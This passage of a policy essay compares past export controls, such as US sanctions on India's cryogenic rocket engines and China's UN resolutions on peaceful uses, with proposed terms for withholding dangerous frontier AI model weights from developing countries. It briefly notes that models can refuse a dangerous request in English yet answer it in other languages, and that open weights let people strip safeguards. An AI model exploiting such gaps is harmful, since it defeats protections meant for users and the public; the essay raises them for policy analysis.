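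In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both agencies, saying the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Seven Western powers, including Japan, had announced this supplier group in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Space rockets and long-range missiles share a lot of technology, and India was developing both.

Indian officials replied that a cryogenic engine is poorly suited to missiles, because crews need hours to load the fuel and can't keep a missile ready to fire. India's long-range missiles used solid fuel. Many Indians also suspected a commercial motive, since American and French companies had offered to sell India similar engines at higher prices. The security concern was probably sincere, but the engine was a poor target if the main aim was to slow India's missiles.

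Russia, which had inherited the contract, gave way in July 1993. It sold India complete engines but not the knowledge to make them, though the contract had promised both. In the same period, the United States compensated Russia for the lost deal with a larger share of the commercial satellite-launch business and a place in the American-led space station.

India started its own cryogenic programme in 1994. Its new rocket first flew in 2001, using a Russian engine. The first flight with an Indian engine failed in 2010, and the first success came in January 2014, more than 21 years after the sanctions. In the meantime, India paid Europe's Arianespace to launch many of its heavier satellites.

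Some of this delay would have happened anyway, because cryogenic engines are difficult to build and India might have struggled even with Russian help. But the sanctions surely caused several years of it. They did much less to slow the missiles that worried the US government. In 2012 India tested a solid-fuel missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres, almost two years before its cryogenic engine worked.

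### Delay against distrust

The computer controls delayed India by a few years at most. The engine controls delayed it by perhaps a decade or more, though the engines had limited military use. India ended up with engineers and institutions it might not otherwise have funded, and Indian politicians still cite both refusals as reasons for self-reliance.

Despite this distrust, India still cooperates when the terms suit it. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016. In July 2025 an Indian rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine launched a radar satellite that India had built with NASA. Resentment seems to have made India insist on having its own alternative while still buying from and working with the country that once refused it.

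Most developing countries couldn't respond as India did. India had a large state research system, thousands of engineers and a government willing to pay for decades of failure. Unlike a frontier AI model, PARAM was also cheap and used parts that anyone could buy. Malawi or Bolivia, if refused access, would be more likely to go without or find another supplier.

### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

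China took the long-running complaint about export controls to the UN General Assembly in 2021, with a resolution called *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*. It refers to the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties and their commitments to peaceful cooperation. The Assembly adopted a second version in December 2022, a third in 2024 and a fourth in December 2026.

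| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2 December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

The resolution received 27 more votes in favour in 2024 (UN General Assembly, 2024) than in the first vote, on Christmas Eve 2021, mostly because 19 more countries took part rather than because countries changed their position. The fall in abstentions accounts for at most eight of the extra votes, and the number of opponents didn't change. Western governments have mostly objected that the resolution presents non-proliferation controls as an obstacle to development and could undermine the supplier groups.

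Developing countries are divided over the resolution. All of the G77's 134 members except Palestine can vote in the Assembly. Even if every vote in favour had come from the group, 55 of them wouldn't have supported the resolution in 2021, and 28 wouldn't have in 2024. Some may have been absent or unable to vote, but the group was still far from the consensus it reaches in its own statements.

The sponsors give some idea of which countries feel most strongly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors, including Cuba, Pakistan, Russia, Syria, Venezuela and 13 African countries. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa were not among them. Nigeria and Rwanda were sponsors by 2024, according to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (First Committee, 2024). Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic AI risks a year earlier, so a government can support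 action on dangerous AI while opposing controls it considers unfair.

In 2024 the committee voted separately on one disputed paragraph of the resolution and kept it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. Argentina, Benin and Bhutan, all G77 members, did not vote for it. Argentina belongs to several supplier groups and helps write the rules that the resolution criticises.

The latest version passed the committee at the end of October 2026. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news service, the foreign ministry said the text urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. A state that thinks its controls comply with its obligations could accept that wording, just as it can accept "incompatible" in the chemical treaty. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December, Beijing time. Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, called the majority large but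 gave no figures in the remarks Xinhua reported.

Guo connected the resolution to AI, saying that rapid advances in such technologies were widening the gap between North and South. He also condemned the misuse of export controls and the building of a technological "iron curtain". But the resolution's strongest arguments come from treaties whose members promised to exchange particular kinds of technology. Governments have made no comparable treaty promise about AI models, so withholding a model may be ungenerous or unfair, but it doesn't break such a promise.

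### The cases compared

| Case | Motive | Breadth | Compensation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group controls, from 1985 | Preventing another programme like Iraq's | Listed chemicals, microbes and equipment; licences, not a ban | General treaty promises of exchange; an offer in 1992 to review the controls | Chemical and drug industries grew outside the group; disputes over denials still hold up BWC talks |
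| Indonesia's H5N1 samples, from 2006 | Fairer access to vaccines | Most virus samples from one country | Vaccines and money, demanded as the price of sharing | Gaps in disease monitoring; a framework for exchange in 2011 |
| First Cray for India, 1987 | Fear of weapons work and Soviet access | One model refused, a smaller one approved | The smaller computer, under American guard | Weather forecasting from 1989; India began its own programme |
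| Cray for Bangalore, to 1992 | Fear of nuclear and missile work | One machine for one institute | None | India withdrew and used PARAM, without American oversight |
| Russian engines for India, 1992 | Missile proliferation; Indians also suspected commercial interests | One technology and two space agencies | Business for Russia; complete engines without the know-how for India | An Indian engine by 2014; little visible effect on Indian missiles |

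Compensation appears to have helped most when the buyer got something it could use for its stated purpose. India used the smaller Cray to forecast the weather and the complete Russian engines to launch satellites. It still built its own computers and engines, but the purchases kept it dealing with its suppliers in the meantime. The influenza framework is the only case in which the countries seeking access helped write the terms, and the only one in which every government involved accepted them.

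Five cases can't show how often controls succeed, especially since three of them concern India. People remember PARAM and the cryogenic engine because India eventually succeeded and its engineers became national heroes. People rarely hear about a laboratory that lost a licence, gave up and moved to other work. Controls that worked as intended are also easy to miss, because a group that couldn't buy the ingredients for a nerve agent has no reason to announce it.

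Some less famous missile programmes failed. In the 1980s Argentina worked with Egypt and Iraq on a ballistic missile called Condor II. Supplier controls and American pressure made parts harder to get, and Argentina abandoned the project in the early 1990s, then joined the missile control group in 1993. Brazil, like India, wanted its own satellite launcher and had trouble buying technology for it. Two launches failed, and in 2003 a third rocket exploded on the ground and killed 21 people. Brazil cancelled the launcher in 2016 without reaching orbit. Export controls were only one cause, alongside small budgets and technical mistakes, but Brazil's experience shows that countries refused a technology don't always manage to build their own version, even though India did.

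## Terms on which restrictions might be accepted

Governments that complain about controls do accept some of them. Brazil resisted nuclear inspections for years, then accepted them when Argentina accepted the same ones. India kept buying American technology after American controls had kept it from getting computers and rocket engines. Past disputes suggest five conditions that make acceptance more likely. These are inferences, because the G77 has never said on what terms it would agree to keep a model's weights private.

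### Five conditions

A rule is easier to defend if it depends on what a model can do and not on the user's nationality. A model that can break into hospital networks is as dangerous when used by a criminal in Ohio as by one in Lagos. But officials need a good measure of capability to write such a rule. The diffusion rule used the amount of computing in training, which is a poor guide to danger because developers get more capability from the same amount each year. Tests such as AISI's simulated network attack measure something closer to the harm that worries people. Even a neutral threshold has unequal effects, since an American company that can't download a model can pay for a hosted one or build its own more easily than a university in Malawi can.

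Restrictions are also easier to accept if the country imposing them binds its own firms and users, because a government that shares the burden is more believable about the danger. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit American chemical plants, and in 2023 the United States finished destroying the chemical weapons it had declared. On AI, the United States relies more on promises. In September 2026 President Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A law restricting foreign users would look bad if American firms were left to regulate themselves. Spy agencies are the hardest case, because few governments would believe that the United States had given up using a model with strong hacking skills.

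The criteria and evidence should be open, so that people outside the restricting country can check the danger and know how to qualify for access. But publishing everything could help attackers, for example by showing which questions got a model to help design a pathogen. As a compromise, the signatories of the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration on AI safety, agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Foreign experts could examine the rest in confidence.

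A restriction should also expire or come up for review. This is easier for AI than for nuclear technology, because withholding a model achieves nothing once an equally capable one is public, a point reflected in the diffusion rule. An expiry date would protect excluded countries better than a review, since officials can review a rule every year and still keep it for decades.

Finally, those affected should have a voice and receive something in return. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that standards reflect the assumptions of whoever writes them, while everyone else pays to adapt. Countries can receive compensation without a voice, as India did in 1987 when it got a smaller Cray supercomputer but no say in the general rules. The closest the Group of 77 has come to stating its terms was in July 2026, when it accepted safety,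 accountability and human oversight as principles but said they "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can apply them.

| Control | Depends on capability | Binds its makers | Open criteria and evidence | Expiry or review | Voice and return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No, five states may keep weapons | Partly | Public rules | Reviewed every five years, no expiry | Both, though members dispute what exporters owe |
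| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Partly, with an exception for India | Partly | Public rules, confidential refusals | No expiry | Little voice for buyers |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | Public rules, confidential inspection reports | Reviewed every five years, no expiry | Both, with a general promise of exchange |
| Australia Group | Partly, since officials judge each buyer | Exports only | Public lists, confidential refusals | Review offered in 1992, no expiry | No voice for outsiders |
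| WHO influenza framework | Yes, one class of viruses | Yes | Yes | Reviewed | Both |
| US diffusion rule | Only for model weights, and only in part | No | Public limits, unexplained ranking | Withdrawn after four months | Neither |
| US order on Fable 5 | No | No | No | Lifted after 18 days, with no date set in advance | Neither |

The chemical treaty and the influenza framework come closest to meeting all five conditions, and governments from every region negotiated the terms of both. But negotiators spent more than a decade on the chemical treaty, and open-weight models catch up with closed ones in months. A government that finds a dangerous model will probably have to restrict it before negotiating. It could still publish its criteria and set an expiry date when it imposes the restriction.

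### Vetted access for public defenders

Of the proposals, giving developing countries' public-sector cyber defenders early use of a withheld model would help those countries soonest. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, called this approach differential access. They described three levels, from promoting access to a model, to managing it, to denying it by default. Even at the strictest level, they would give defenders priority so that they can prepare before attackers get something similar.

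In a developing country, the obvious users of a hosted model are the national cyber-response team, the central bank, the electricity company and the main hospitals. The cost would be modest, at $13.4 million a year if all 134 G77 governments each used $100,000 worth.

Choosing the users is harder. A developer could rely on the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association whose members sponsor new ones. That would be fairer than a list drawn up in Washington, but not free of politics, since the association suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022.

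Many countries also have no incident-response team to receive access. High-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). There are about 25 low-income countries, so most would need a neighbour's or regional team to act for them.

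Public testers need access too. allAfrica (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel has found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Wolof, its developer in California is unlikely to discover this, but testers in Dakar might. Their results would give Senegal some evidence of its own when governments discuss what to restrict.

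### Publication once defences are ready

Vetted access fits well with a delay. Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued in 2025 for using an "adaptation buffer" to strengthen defences, rather than trying to permanently stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. The buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Özcan and colleagues instead propose a tiered scheme in which developers would publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks.

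Toner's buffer ends whether or not anyone has used the time well, while the evidence that Özcan and colleagues want might never arrive. A delay could combine the two approaches, with a fixed end date that a developer or regulator could extend only by publishing new evidence of danger. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the evidence should probably matter more than the date.

Someone also has to decide when defences are ready for a model to be published. For hacking, a reasonable measure is the share of model-discovered flaws that software makers have fixed and users have patched. Officials who measured this only in rich countries would allow publication while hospitals in Malawi were still running the old software, but if they waited for every hospital to update, they would never allow it. Including poorer countries in the sample would at least show officials how many users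 there were still unprotected when they made the decision.

### Shared compute and other benefits

Benefit sharing gives countries part of a technology's gains, often in return for accepting limits on it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed for AI, such as chips, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. The G77 asks mostly for resources. A restriction on weights removes one form of access. Hosted access is the closest substitute, but the supplier can cut the user off.

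Shared compute would reduce that dependence. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that two networks of developing-country campaign groups want "a global facility for public compute", in which a central hub would coordinate research centres for scientists from poorer countries to use. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of chips that would guarantee each country a basic level of computing power. Equipping a pool with 1,600 chips, at about $50,000 each, would cost about $80 million.

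A more ambitious plan is for countries to build a frontier model together. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes that "bridge powers", meaning capable countries other than the United States and China, pool compute, data and staff. Bengio and his colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries, but they concede that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment. Brazil or India might join as partners, while Chad would depend on what the partners chose to share.

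Sharing money has its own timing problem. Under the "windfall clause" that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world economy. Companies might sign because the promise costs them little today, but a ministry that loses access to a model this year gets nothing from it.

### An inspection body modelled on the IAEA

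In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, to inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and limit deployment. The comparison might also appeal to developing countries because the IAEA provides technical help. An AI agency that checked safeguards in California and trained testers in Nairobi would meet two of the five conditions.

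Because inspectors can't trace published copies, the agency would have to confirm before publication that a developer had run the agreed tests and stored the weights securely.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would restrict chip exports to those countries. This gives governments a strong reason to join and puts pressure on a supplier that stays outside. But a poor country that wanted to comply and couldn't afford a regulator might lose both trade and chips, which would in effect be technology denial, even if unintended. Such a country would need money and a long grace period.

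The United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) proposed a global AI fund and a network for developing skills, but suggested that governments might need an agency with powers of verification and enforcement only if the risks became more serious.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can supply evidence that is outside US or Chinese control. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Euronews (2026). In June 2026 the members warned that malicious users, or AI acting by itself, could cause "catastrophic harm", quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The G77 has already cited the same experts on the concentration of computing power, so it would find their warnings about misuse harder to dismiss than one from the US Commerce Department. But the panel assesses existing research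 and can't require a company to hand over a model for testing.

Governments can discuss that evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended its first session in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Among the themes that the co-chairs say came up repeatedly are AI divides, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. Their summary is an account of a discussion, so it does not commit anyone to restrict or publish a model.

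Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-led the session on safety and went further. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they call for developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also want a trust fund so that poorer governments and researchers can attend the talks. Costa Rica belongs to the G77 and has suffered a serious cyberattack. Its minister's article shows that a developing country's government can favour testing before release, though it does not represent the G77's position.

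The most prominent request came from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who asked governments at the Barbados summit on 23 November to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and help for countries that can't carry these out alone. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

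"It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said of the proposal, according to Global Issues. Governments would use it to build their own safety systems, so it couldn't stop a company from publishing weights. It could still supply the shared tests that a capability rule needs. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to finish the work. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is the clear place to negotiate the tests, but the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel and may not want the UN to set the tests.

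### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered a smaller group on 9 November. The Dutch government's text of the Paris Call lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica.

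Bahrain and Sierra Leone are the only G77 members on the Dutch list. China, Google and Meta are not on it, and neither is the United States, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Without China, the Call doesn't cover the companies that publish the leading open-weight models.

Developers that signed the declaration acknowledged the risk of people removing a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". They also promised to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes any copy that someone else has downloaded. Sellers of closed models and publishers of open ones could all sign this wording because it describes the problem without choosing a remedy. Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks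 it lacks effective enforcement.

The Paris Call is stronger on sharing evidence than on giving developing countries a say. Its most useful promise to them is to make test methods and results more accessible "to countries across different regions", because a ministry in Freetown, for example, could then judge a restriction for itself.

### Why the terms might fail

Sharing AI can spread the capability that a restriction is meant to contain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) raises this problem in discussing an international body that would bring advanced AI to underserved countries. Research on nuclear aid gives some reason to take the concern seriously. Hosted access is the safest form of sharing. Shared compute is harder to police, because the chips a university uses to adapt a model to Swahili can also be used to remove its safeguards.

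Promised benefits may also not arrive. A restriction can take effect within hours, but a data centre takes years to build, and voluntary donors can change their minds. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from a think tank that developing countries' governments set up, calls for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress". The best protection is a benefit delivered on the day the restriction starts, such as accounts on a hosted model, rather than a pledge of future chips.

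A supplier outside the agreement can make both sides' concessions pointless. As Özcan and colleagues note, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Macron suggested making agreement to the Paris principles a condition of access to markets. That would put more pressure on Alibaba, which sells cloud services, than on a laboratory that gives its models away. China could also offer its partners in the World AI Cooperation Organization what others withhold. Only an agreement that includes China would solve this. Until there is one, any delay should end when an outsider publishes an equivalent model.

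The same few states may also run the safety bodies. Europeans, counting Turkey, hold 12 of the scientific panel's 40 seats, according to Euronews, though Europe and Turkey together have about a tenth of the world's people. Most advanced testing institutes are in rich countries, and a committee delegate from Lesotho, for example, who can't run a test has to trust those who can. Song Haitao, a panel member from the Shanghai AI Research Institute, told the Geneva meeting that developing countries generally lack the capacity for technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting, according to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua. Giving these countries a say in decisions therefore includes training testers.

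### A twelve-month delay under two rules

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January that is very good at breaking into government and hospital systems, but must wait until the end of December to publish the weights. Suppose also that Zambia's national cyber-response team looks after 600 public systems with flaws the model could exploit, and can repair 40 a month with its present tools or 100 a month with the model. These numbers are invented to make the effect of each rule easier to see.

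Under a nationality rule, only Americans may use the hosted model during the year. The Zambian team benefits from repairs that American firms make to common software. The figure of 40 a month already accounts for those repairs. Officials in Lusaka learn about the rule from the news, and they have no test result to examine and nobody to apply to.

Under a capability rule, the company publishes a summary of the test the model failed and withholds the weights from everyone. American and Zambian defenders apply for hosted access under the same published criteria, and Zambia's team gets it after one month. The delay in releasing the weights ends in December, or earlier if someone else publishes an equally capable model.

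| Rule | Systems still vulnerable if a rival publishes after six months | Systems still vulnerable after twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality rule | 360 | 120 |
| Capability rule, no access for Zambia's team | 360 | 120 |
| Capability rule, access after one month | 60 | 0 |
| Capability rule, access after five months | 300 | 0 |

A rule based on a model's capabilities leaves Zambia as exposed as one based on nationality unless it also grants Zambia access. Its neutral wording might reduce resentment, but only access would help the country repair its systems. Slow vetting wastes most of the advantage of early access if a rival publishes a similar model soon afterwards, so the developer should approve national teams before it has a dangerous model to offer them.

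The capability rule has drawbacks too. More than a hundred teams would be using the model, and a corrupt employee in one of them could use it to attack a bank, so the company would have to watch for that. A Zambian university that wanted the weights for research would wait the full year under either rule. A country with no cyber-response team would do no better than the outcome in the second row of the table, however fair the criteria were.
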